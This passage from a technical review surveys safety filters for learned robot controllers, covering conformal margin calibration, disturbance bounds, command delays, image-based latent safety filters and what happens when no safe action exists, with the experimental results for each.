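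For the running robots, they also adjusted the margin during training. After each step, the margin grows by 0.95γ if the residual exceeded it and shrinks by 0.05γ otherwise, where γ is a small constant. One miss cancels nineteen covered steps, so the margin settles where about 5% of residuals exceed it. Walker broke its speed limit on 2.4% of steps with the adaptive margin and on 31.9% with the margin fixed at its calibrated value. For HalfCheetah, the figures were 0.0% and 72.3%. But the rule controls only the long-run share of misses, so it gives no bound for any single episode. The margin also keeps changing with the policy, and they froze it when training ended.

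Even a well-calibrated margin applies only to the machine that produced the data. With 5% more mass, the three-dimensional quadrotor broke its altitude limit in every episode.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a percentile of past errors to bound the next error. In the method described in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the designer collects K errors on data not used to fit the model, sorts them and chooses a failure probability δ. The bound is the p-th smallest error, where p is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 errors and a δ of 5%, it is the 95th smallest. With the same δ and fewer than 19 errors, p is larger than K and the bound is infinite, because so few errors cannot support a 95% claim.

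If the 99 old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the bound with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any model and any shape of error distribution. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) informally describes exchangeability as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time.

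The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. An unlucky set may contain mostly small errors and give a bound that is too low. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter method that limits this risk. With 200 errors and a target of 90% coverage, the ordinary method uses the 181st smallest error as the bound. The stricter method uses the 196th smallest, which gives 90% confidence that the bound from the set actually drawn achieves 90% coverage.

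A bound for one step guarantees little over a long episode. At 95% coverage, about 25 of 500 steps have a residual beyond the margin. Suppose the designer wants at most a 5% chance of failure over the whole episode. The standard argument adds up the failure probabilities of the steps, so each step may have at most 0.01%. The recipe then needs at least 9,999 errors in the calibration set to give a finite bound, or 79,999 if the layer enforces eight constraints. Kushwaha and Biron's calibration sets would have given an infinite margin on every cart-pole and quadrotor task. Their Walker broke its speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but about 80% of episodes contained at least one violation.

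Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues score each run by its largest model error, which avoids adding up steps. Nine runs are then enough for a finite 90% bound on the error throughout a new run. The margin is wider because it has to cover each run's worst moment.

### When the margin changes the policy

Exchangeability fails when the policy changes, because the calibration errors came from the old policy and the new one visits different states and takes different actions. A safety layer changes the policy's behaviour by design. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe a circular dependence in which the margin determines the controller's actions, and those actions determine the errors the margin has to cover.

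In one of their examples, a calibrated margin makes a safe system unsafe. The constraint is x ≥ 0. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but it actually changes at the rate −(1 + x)u, so a positive action lowers x instead of raising it. The calibration policy holds u at −0.3 for two seconds, which raises x from any starting point between 0 and 1, so every run is safe. The 90% margin from these runs is about 1.34. With that margin, the filter treats every starting point as too close to the boundary and applies a positive action to raise x. This lowers x, and essentially every run crosses the boundary. A wider margin would make the filter apply a larger action. The example is artificial, but the model has the same fault as the quadrotor model with the reversed motor.

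In a more realistic test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles. The error margin was meant to cover 90% of whole runs. A margin calibrated once, on the first policy, covered only 66.8% of runs under the resulting policy. Recalibrating after every policy update, but always applying the result to the next policy, raised coverage to 87.2%. No run hit an obstacle in either case, even though coverage fell short of the target both times. On a pendulum task, calibrating once worked well.

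Their own method adds an allowance for the change in policy. Let r be the present margin, q the bound measured under the present policy, and κ a limit on how much the error can grow per unit of change in the margin. The new margin must be at least q + κ·|new margin − r|. If r is 2, q is 1 and κ is 0.3, the smallest possible new margin is 1.23. In the maze, this method covered 99.8% of runs. However, κ is hard to find. Its theoretical value depends on how sharply the real system and the policy can respond, and it grows exponentially with the length of the run. The proof that the margin converges also requires κ to be below one third.

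Other methods correct for the change in the data. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights old calibration data according to how the policy has changed, which requires starting from a safe policy. It also notes that the quantities needed for such weights are hard to evaluate in high-dimensional problems. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives more weight to recent data and proves that the loss of coverage is small if the distribution drifts slowly. But no method can guarantee coverage under an arbitrary change. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss of coverage by a standard distance between the old and new distributions, but this distance is impractical to estimate directly.

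People can also react to a new policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a robot that keeps a safety radius around a pedestrian, based on how pedestrians moved during calibration. Using that radius changes the robot's path, which changes how the pedestrian responds, so the radius is out of date. Kushwaha and Biron instead evaluate their own filters by testing the finished controller on fresh episodes.

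### Assuming the worst disturbance

Robust control assumes a limit on the prediction error that holds for every state and action, so the limit still applies when the policy changes. If the prediction is never off by more than r, and h changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, tightening the condition on h by L·r covers every possible error. The one-step guarantee then holds for any policy and for episodes of any length, provided the layer always finds an action that meets the tightened condition.

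However, someone has to supply r. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that r depends on how the machine operates and is usually unknown, and that estimates from data tend to be too low. The largest error in a thousand recorded flights, for example, may be smaller than the largest possible error.

A limit that is too high also causes problems. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) tested this in a simulated crowd, where a robot with a top speed of 0.6 metres per second had to pass five agents moving at 0.9. An adversary could briefly push a nearby agent towards the robot. Filters designed for small disturbances allowed too many collisions, while filters designed for large ones often kept the robot from finishing.

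So and colleagues argue that a limit on each moment's disturbance describes brief gusts poorly. If the limit is high enough for the strongest gust, the filter has to guard against a gust that strong blowing without pause. They instead limit the total disturbance over time, so a push of strength 3 for a tenth of a second counts the same as a push of strength 0.3 for a full second. They define the safety of a state as the smallest total disturbance that could cause a failure from there, given a fixed fallback controller. A robot driving away from a nearby box gets a high score, because only a large push could turn it back into the box.

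In the crowd, this filter gave a better trade-off between avoiding collisions and finishing than any limit on momentary disturbances that they tried. On a real four-legged robot that had to avoid a small drone, it had the highest safety rate of the filters they compared. But a steady wind eventually uses up any fixed budget. The guarantee also applies only to the exact score, but their system uses a neural network's estimate.

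### Violations between checks

So far, the checks have considered the machine only at the moments when the layer runs, so they can miss a collision between those moments. Suppose a robot moving at 2 metres per second is 5 centimetres in front of a post 10 centimetres wide, and the layer checks it every tenth of a second. The model predicts that the robot will be 5 centimetres beyond the post at the next check. Both positions satisfy the constraint, and the prediction can be accurate for that moment, but the robot hits the post on the way.

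Filters based on continuous-time barrier conditions have a related problem, because they limit how fast h may fall but check that limit only when they choose a command. Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, simulated a wheeled robot driving around a circular obstacle to a target, with a new command every 0.1 seconds. A standard filter let the robot cross the obstacle's boundary when it started facing the obstacle or 15 degrees to one side.

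Their remedy adds a margin for the time between commands. If the barrier value's rate of change can vary by at most M per second, the value can fall at most ½MΔt² below a straight-line prediction during a step of length Δt. With M at 2 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the shortfall is at most 0.01. Halving the step cuts that limit to 0.0025. With this margin, the robot never crossed the boundary, but from every starting angle tested it reached a point where no command could satisfy all the constraints, including the requirement to reach the target on time. Liu and colleagues then let the optimiser relax the limit on how fast the barrier value could fall, while still keeping the value from going below zero. With that change, the robot reached the target safely from every starting angle.

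For some systems, the designer can calculate how often the safety layer must run. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (2026) derives the longest allowable time between runs for a robot controlled by setting its acceleration. This limit depends on two constants that set how quickly the robot may approach an obstacle, and it is shorter when they permit a faster approach. It is 0.31 seconds if both constants are 2, and 0.06 seconds if both are 10. The proof assumes that the obstacle's velocity is constant between runs and that the robot accelerates exactly as commanded.

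### Delayed commands

A command can also take effect too late. The cart from the earlier example moves at 1 metre per second and needs 0.5 metres to stop. If its brakes respond a tenth of a second after the command, it travels 0.1 metres before it starts to slow. A layer that ignores the delay commands braking 0.5 metres from the wall, so the cart hits it at 0.45 metres per second. Old sensor readings have a similar effect, because the layer calculates from a position that the cart has already left. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, warns that outdated measurements and late actuation can cause violations even in systems that otherwise perform acceptably.

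Kushwaha and Biron delayed every action by one step, which their filter did not account for. To test whether the learned model caused the resulting failures, they replaced it with the simulator's own physical model, whose one-step errors were 10 to 1,000 times smaller. The results hardly changed. With the accurate model, 93% of episodes were unsafe on one cart-pole task and 100% on the other. Without a filter, 77% to 100% were unsafe. The quadrotors with filters had no unsafe episodes under the same delay. The cart-pole is probably more sensitive because the pole keeps falling until the correction takes effect.

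Even an accurate model mispredicts while the machine is still executing the previous action, because it predicts the effect of the new one. In a linear model, the error is the effect of the difference between the two actions, so it is largest when the filter makes a sudden correction, usually close to the constraint.

If the designer knows the delay, the layer can predict where the machine will be when the new command takes effect and check the command from there. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes shields that account for the longest possible observation delay by permitting only actions that are safe in every state the system might have reached by now. Its tests used a driving simulator, with pedestrians and with other cars at intersections.

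*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) uses a filter whose model contains no delay. The filter predicts the state several steps ahead with the command held constant, and applies the barrier condition to the last predicted state. In a simulation with a one-step delay, the system stayed within its position and speed limits when the filter predicted more than one step ahead. The designer still needs an upper bound on the delay to choose how many steps to predict.

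So and colleagues tested the filters on six simulated robots that had to swap places. Each robot's acceleration approached the commanded value gradually, a lag that none of the filters had been trained on. The filter with a total disturbance budget performed best as the lag increased. A filter trained against a limit on momentary disturbances performed comparably at moderate lags but much worse at longer ones.

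## Checking what the layer can see

For the robots so far, engineers could list the state, such as position and speed, and write the constraint as a formula. They can do neither for a robot that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They can't measure where each sweet lies or calculate how the bag will crumple, but they can see from a camera image that sweets have landed on the table. A latent safety filter learns to check actions from such images. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) built one by adapting the value function of reachability analysis.

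### How a latent safety filter decides

Two of the filter's four learned parts form a world model, which learns from recordings of the robot and needs no equations of motion. The first part is an encoder, which compresses the camera images and readings such as the arm's joint angles into a list of numbers called a latent. The second is a transition model, which predicts the next latent from the current one and an action. The latents had 544 numbers in the simulated tasks and nearly 100,000 on a real arm.

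The third part, a failure classifier, learns from images labelled as safe or failed. It gives each latent z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if the scene shows a failure. The score replaces the cart's distance to the wall and, like that distance, describes only the present moment.

The fourth part is a value function V, which extends this score to future steps using the same recursion as for the cart. A latent has too many numbers for a grid, so the program approximates V with reinforcement learning. It encodes a recorded scene, tries actions in the world model (for up to 25 steps in the car task below) and adjusts V to match the lowest scores that follow. It also trains a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. All this training happens in the world model, so the robot does not have to cause any spills beyond those already in the recordings.

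On the real arm, the filter made a decision 15 times a second:

1. The encoder turns the latest images into a latent.
2. The task policy, or a person operating the arm remotely, proposes an action.
3. The transition model predicts the latent that would follow.
4. The value function scores the predicted latent.
5. If the score is above 0.3, the arm executes the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the safety policy's action.

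In theory the threshold could be zero. A positive one leaves room for numerical errors and delays.

In a simulated example, an arm knocked two blocks hard enough to topple them. The classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when the blocks were lying down. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip. At step 14, they were still in the safe set but no longer in the recoverable set.

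### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first measured the filter's errors on a task simple enough to solve exactly. A simulated car drives at 1 metre per second and can go straight or turn left or right. It must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The filter received an overhead image and the car's heading. They trained its world model on 2,000 runs of random driving.

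The filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. Since 22% of the states were unsafe, it accepted about 1.4% of the unsafe states and refused about 2.7% of the safe ones. A comparison filter that knew the car's exact position wrongly classed more of all states as safe (1.1%) and fewer as unsafe (0.8%). Both filters used the same approximate learning method, so errors remained even with perfect sensing.

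A separate test started the image-based safety policy from 250 states in which an exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The policy avoided it in 240 cases, and the policy given exact positions did so in 246.

The team also trained a world model on data with no right turns. The resulting filter wrongly marked states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. When the data omits a hazard instead of an escape maneuver, the filter makes the opposite error and marks unsafe states as safe.

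In the second task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling, yet it toppled a block in 36% of runs. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, an earlier method whose critic (a network that scores actions by their expected consequences) estimates the risk of a future violation. Both methods used the same world model and failure classifier.

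| Filter | Lifted without toppling | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Halving SQRL's threshold made the arm stall in most runs and prevented few accidents. With the latent filter, the arm still toppled a block in 20% of runs, compared with 22% for the stricter SQRL. Each row covers 50 runs, so that difference is a single run, and the latent filter's clear advantage is that the arm finished the task. The comparison includes only one threshold for the latent filter, so it doesn't show how sensitive the filter is to that setting.

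The third task used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. When a person operating the arm tried to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed the arm when the person swung the bag from side to side, and it did not interfere when they lifted the bag by its open end.

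The same filter then supervised two policies that had learned by imitation. The first was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted real bags by the closed end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24% of the bag's contents. The second policy had learned a good grasp. It dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

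Finally, the team replayed a movement known to cause a spill, using bags and backgrounds absent from the training data. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with ordinary and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With the ordinary M&M's, it began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder represented the new bags as similar objects, but the transition model had not been trained on how they move.

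Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, found a similar gap between recognising a scene and predicting the next one. They built filters on several existing image encoders. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without its hand touching the bowl. Without a filter, it violated this constraint for an average of 4.98 steps per episode. With a filter based on an encoder called R3M, the average fell to 1.88 when a critic scored the proposed action directly, but rose to 8.14 when the filter first predicted the next latent. R3M's predictions were poor, and acting on them was worse than using no filter. With DINO, an encoder whose predictions were accurate, predicting first worked better than scoring the action directly. They also found that an encoder that supported a good failure classifier did not necessarily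 support a good filter.

### Hazards that the sensors only partly reveal

A filter can't react to a hazard that its latent state doesn't encode. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two cases. In an estimation gap, the sensors don't show whether the system is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the sensors show a failure once it happens but give too little warning.

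The team created an estimation gap by having an arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay below 72°C, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan in time. A filter with colour and infrared cameras did so in all 20 trials. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift the pan in 85% of them.

The usual accuracy figure did little to reveal this. A simple classifier using the colour images labelled 87% of scenes correctly, but most scenes were safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe scenes and on unsafe ones, was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kim and colleagues prefer to estimate how much the images reduce uncertainty about the safety label. The estimated reduction was 22% for the colour images and 80% for the infrared images.

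In one simulation, a car heats up while it is inside a hot region but looks burnt in the colour image only after it leaves. A filter trained on colour images learned to stop the car inside the region. The value function rated this as safe because no visible failure followed, even though the car was overheating. A filter trained on infrared images learned to drive the car out.

For the wax, the team found a remedy that needed the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it intervened earlier than the filter with both cameras, and at more variable temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not observe how hot the wax was.

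The prediction gap appeared with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The robot had to avoid spilling rice, but a camera could not show whether the bottle was full until rice came out. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once.

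Kim and colleagues then used conformal calibration on the 50 spills to set each filter's threshold, aiming to accept at most 12% of spilling movements. The camera-only filter had to refuse any movement with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the threshold for the filter with touch could be 24%. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter let the robot pour in 14% of runs, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the camera-only filter allowed it in 18% of runs and the filter with touch in 60%. Calibration could limit missed spills without touch, but only by making the filter refuse more harmless pours.

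An encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows, so that safe and unsafe scenes have nearly the same latent, as *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* found. Falsified sensor data can also mislead a check. Researchers such as Rober, Rose and How (*GUARDIAN*, 2026) are developing defences.

### Harmless predictions in unfamiliar situations

A world model always returns a prediction, even for a situation its training data did not cover. Because it has learned to produce latents like those in its training recordings, it tends to predict a familiar scene even when the situation is unfamiliar. If the recordings contain few accidents, the predicted scene is usually safe.

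Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data contained no runs in which the car entered one of them. When the model had to predict the result of driving into that region, it wrongly predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere in the image. The value function gave this safe place a high score, so the action would pass the check comfortably. A stricter threshold may not help, because the high score is for a wrongly predicted position.

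Checking whether the predicted latent looks unusual is also unreliable, because the model has already replaced the unusual scene with an ordinary one. Seo and colleagues therefore test whether the combination of current latent and action is familiar. They train five or ten small networks to predict the next latent. Each network starts from different random values and outputs a range of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The uncertainty of a step is

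u = H(average of all the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If all the networks predict the same wide range, the outcome is random but familiar, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range in a different place, u is high, which suggests that the networks lack data.

The filter treats a step as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. It replaces the classifier's score with

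min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. Suppose the predicted scene has a comfortable score of 0.8, but u is 1.5 and ε is 1. With κ at 1, the combined score is −0.5. The value function learns from these combined scores, so it also marks states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar situation, and the safety policy learns to prefer familiar actions.

The threshold comes from conformal calibration on held-out recordings. In the car task, there is a 95% probability that at least 95% of the steps in a new run fall below the threshold, provided the run resembles the recordings. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not establish what share of unfamiliar ones the filter will detect.

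In one test, the car's training data consisted of 1,000 expert runs that stayed out of danger and 50 random ones. A latent filter without the uncertainty test accepted 30% of unsafe states, and the new filter accepted 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, with the car heading for the obstacle, the new filter raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82%. When the training data included 500 random runs instead of 50, the two filters classified states equally well.

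The team also simulated an arm pulling the middle block out of a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty test. The filter with the uncertainty test replaced 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary one, and left 8% of runs unfinished instead of 1%. A version that did not separate randomness from lack of data failed slightly less often, in 18% of runs, but left 28% unfinished.

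With a different task policy, trained by imitation, the ordinary latent filter raised the failure rate to 51%, from 44% with no filter. The uncertainty test reduced the failure rate to 15% but raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 28%.

On a real robot arm playing Jenga, the team replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the new one. Because every replayed movement was a known failure, the test measures how often a filter misses hazards, not how often it refuses movements unnecessarily. The arrangement of the blocks also varied only slightly.

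Seo and colleagues caution that the prediction for a familiar step can still be wrong. Their method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbance or visual distraction. They also propose halting the robot when even the safety policy's action has an uncertain outcome.

### Adjusting to observed errors

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks in Seo and colleagues' filter agreed with one another, so their uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Another filter, ACoFi, adapts by checking whether its value function is consistent with the rule used to train it. That check also missed the change, because the value function was trained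 on the same faulty model.

After every step, Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the residual, which is the distance between the predicted latent and the one the encoder infers from the new image. The filter uses recent residuals to set a radius around its next prediction, then searches within that radius for the latent with the lowest value. It accepts the proposed action only if this worst value is above the threshold.

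Suppose the predicted latent has a value of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. If recent predictions were accurate, the search radius is small, the worst value within it may be 0.45, and the action passes. If they were poor, the larger search area may contain a latent with a value of 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the safety policy takes over. The residual rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

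The radius grows after a miss and shrinks otherwise, much like Kushwaha and Biron's adaptive margin. It has an upper limit, calibrated on recorded runs, because a very large radius would include latents that correspond to no possible scene. The filter starts at this limit because it has no residuals yet.

The guarantee limits how often the residual exceeds the radius, but not the number of accidents. With the settings used for the simulated arm, the share of steps where this happens is at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T in at least 95% of runs, where T is the number of steps. For a run of 100 steps, that allows 47%. The guarantee also requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's interventions can violate this requirement if the calibration data contain no recoveries.

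In the simulated task, an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the world model made only its ordinary errors, the new filter failed least often and succeeded about as often as the others. The researchers then created larger errors by changing the model's time step or delaying its images. Seo and colleagues' filter then failed least often, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the task most often, with far fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter or ACoFi.

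They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, as in the Jenga test, but this time half of them were successful. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and Seo and colleagues' filter both prevented most of the failures, while the other two prevented few. When the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

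The search for the worst latent raised the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which still fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 decisions a second. A more basic limit is that the filter can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong, so the correction comes too late if the first large error causes the accident. The method is also unlikely to help with a hazard that the sensors miss altogether, such as the temperature of the wax, because the predicted and observed latents can agree perfectly when neither contains information about it.

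## When no acceptable action is left

A projection layer can correct an action only if some action satisfies every safety constraint and lies within the actuators' limits. If no such action exists, the correction problem is infeasible.

For a filter with one constraint, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test. The constraint has the form

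a·u ≥ b

where u lists the commands to the actuators, a lists how strongly each command raises the barrier value, and b is the total effect that safety requires at this moment. Each actuator has its greatest effect at one end of its range. If M is the sum of these greatest effects, an acceptable action exists exactly when b ≤ M. Suppose a machine has two thrusters with commands from −1 to 1, and one unit of either command raises the barrier value by 1. M is then 2, so the thrusters can meet a requirement of 1.6 but not one of 2.5.

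### How the correction becomes infeasible

Weak or slow actuators keep M small. In a flight simulation by Autenrieb and colleagues, each of an aircraft's four control surfaces could deflect by up to 0.5 radians, at no more than 2 radians per second. The filter chose a new command every hundredth of a second, so a surface could move at most 0.02 radians per step. Together, the four surfaces were still strong enough for the filter to find an acceptable command at all 2,200 steps and keep the angle of attack within its limit of 0.24 radians. Without the filter, the angle reached 0.41 radians.

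Constraints can also conflict, even if the machine could satisfy each one alone. *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (Chen, Sun and Liu, 2025) describes a humanoid robot with its wrist between two shelves that are too close together for the required clearance. One constraint requires the wrist to move away from the upper shelf and the other requires it to move away from the lower one, so no motion satisfies both. The robot could still slide its arm out parallel to the shelves, so the fault is in how the designer wrote the constraints. In other cases a collision is unavoidable, for example when an obstacle approaches a robot that has no room to retreat.

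Such conflicts are hard to rule out in advance. Chen and colleagues' robot needs more than 200 constraints at a time, and they know of no method for designing that many barriers to be compatible. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that testing each barrier separately does not establish that any single action satisfies them all. Safety can also conflict with the task. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) considers filters that must keep the system safe and also bring it to a target. At some states, no action satisfies both requirements.

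A larger margin for prediction error raises b but leaves M unchanged. In Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole tasks, one motor has to keep both the cart's position and the pole's angle within limits. Every policy passed the safety test with half the calibrated margin or none, but with eight times the calibrated margin, the constraints became incompatible and every policy failed.

Finally, the machine may already be outside the recoverable set. When the barrier includes stopping distance, the cart at 0.65 metres, moving at 1 metre per second, has a barrier value of −0.15. The usual barrier condition would require this value to rise, but even full braking only holds it constant. Kushwaha and Biron's filter therefore requires only that negative values do not fall (apart from the margin). With no margin, full braking meets this condition, but the cart still hits the wall, at a lower speed. The filter's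 problem can therefore be feasible even when the machine cannot stay safe.

A solver can also fail to find an action that exists. Autenrieb and colleagues gave a standard solver 1,920 feasible problems, and it failed on seven, all close to the limit b = M. Their method needs at most two steps per actuator and can report three results: a verified command, a verified impossibility, or a case that rounding errors leave unresolved. Many filters can't distinguish impossible problems from unresolved ones. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025) note in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that at 20 to 50 decisions a second, solvers often return the same "infeasible" status whether the problem has no solution or the solver stopped early.

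### What the machine executes instead

If the filter's problem is infeasible and the programmer has not provided for that case, the filter returns no command (*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, 2026). Detecting infeasibility can also take too long. In *ElastiQP*, Morton, Arrizabalaga and colleagues (2026) measured a standard solver that took more than 90 milliseconds to report infeasibility on a humanoid's control problem, where the control loop allowed 1 millisecond. An implementation can hand over to a backup controller, but it also has several other options.

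| What the machine executes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The policy's original action | The machine behaves as if it had no layer, just after the check has refused the action |
| The last accepted action | The layer chose it for an earlier state, and it may carry the machine further towards the limit |
| A correction computed without actuator limits, then clipped to them | One actuator falls short while another has strength to spare |
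| The action with the greatest effect on the barrier | It can be abrupt, and it ignores the task and all other constraints |
| A relaxed solution | It violates a constraint, although the solver reports success |

Chen and colleagues tested the first option in simulation. Their baseline passed the original action through whenever the problem was infeasible, and the robot's arms hit obstacles. Yet in many tests, the baseline had fewer infeasible problems than the filters that handled them properly, so a low rate of infeasible problems is weak evidence of safety. The simulated obstacles were not solid, and the baseline let the arms swing through them into free space, where few constraints applied. The other filters kept the arms near the obstacles, where constraints often conflict, but did not let them touch.

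With the two thrusters, clipping can miss a safe action that is available. Suppose the policy proposes 0.8 for one and 0 for the other, and safety requires a total of 1.6. Without limits, the smallest correction adds 0.4 to each command, giving 1.2 and 0.4. Clipping the first to its limit of 1 leaves a total of only 1.4, although (1, 0.6) would meet the requirement. Autenrieb and colleagues' method finds that action by fixing the first thruster at its limit and assigning the remaining correction to the second.

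### Slack and exact penalties

The usual remedy is to add slack, written s here. Suppose the action is a single number u, the policy proposes 0, and safety requires at least 1, which the actuator can deliver. With a quadratic penalty of weight 10, the filter

minimises u² + 10s², subject to u + s ≥ 1 and s ≥ 0.

For any u up to 1, the smallest permitted slack is 1 − u, so the objective is u² + 10(1 − u)². Its derivative, 2u − 20(1 − u), is zero at u = 10/11, or about 0.91. The filter therefore violates the constraint by 0.09 although an acceptable action was available. This happens because a quadratic penalty penalizes small violations very little. At u = 0.99, the slack adds only 0.001 to the objective, whereas removing it would increase the penalty for changing the action by 0.02. With weight w instead of 10, the filter returns u = w/(1 + w), so a higher weight reduces the violation but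 never eliminates it.

With a linear penalty of the same weight, the filter minimises u² + 10s instead. For u up to 1, this objective is u² + 10(1 − u). Its derivative, 2u − 10, is negative over that range, so the objective falls until the constraint holds at u = 1. Beyond 1 the slack is zero and the objective is u², which rises, so the filter returns exactly 1.

This works only if the weight is high enough. With a weight of 1.5, the derivative would be 2u − 1.5 and the filter would stop at u = 0.75, short of the required 1. The threshold is 2, the rate at which the minimum cost rises as the safety requirement increases from 1. This rate is called the constraint's multiplier. Morton and colleagues state more generally that if the problem without slack has a solution and every weight exceeds its constraint's multiplier, the relaxed problem has the same solution, with zero slack. A penalty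 with this property is called exact.

The multiplier varies with the situation. If safety required 6 instead of 1, the multiplier would be 12, and a safety layer with a linear penalty of weight 10 would return only 5. Morton and colleagues found that multipliers in their robot problems were often 1 or less. They suggest a weight of about 1,000 rather than an extremely large one, which would cause numerical errors. Kushwaha and Biron use the same weight.

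When no acceptable action exists, the type of penalty affects which constraints the machine breaks. According to *Efficient ADMM for Soft-Constrained Quadratic Programs via Generalized Slack Projections* (2026), quadratic penalties spread small violations over many constraints, while another type penalizes only the largest violation. Morton and colleagues measured this spreading on a simulated humanoid by tightening one constraint until it conflicted with the others. Their solver, which uses a linear penalty, violated one constraint, while two solvers with quadratic penalties violated 28 and 29.

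The weights also determine which constraint the solver relaxes. In another of their examples, a robot is stuck in a corner with an obstacle approaching. If the walls have the higher weight, the robot accepts a collision. If the obstacle has the higher weight, the robot crosses a wall's boundary. Their solver can relax actuator limits too, so the designer has to give those limits a high weight, or the motors may not be able to execute the computed command. Chen and colleagues avoid this by never relaxing the actuator limits.

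*Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) recommends a linear penalty for real robots with many barriers. It cautions that relaxation enforces safety in most cases but does not guarantee it.

### Slack that nobody records

Suppose the actuator in the example can reach only 0.6. Both penalties return 0.6, with a slack of 0.4. The solver reports success, the command is within the actuator's limits, and the layer has moved the action in the safe direction. In a log that lists only proposed and executed actions, this would look like a successful intervention, even though the executed action falls well short of what safety requires.

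The log should therefore include the slack for each constraint at every step. With an exact linear penalty, positive slack means that no acceptable action existed. With a quadratic penalty, it may mean only that a small violation gave a lower objective value, as with the 0.09 above. For a single constraint, recording whether b ≤ M shows whether an acceptable action existed.

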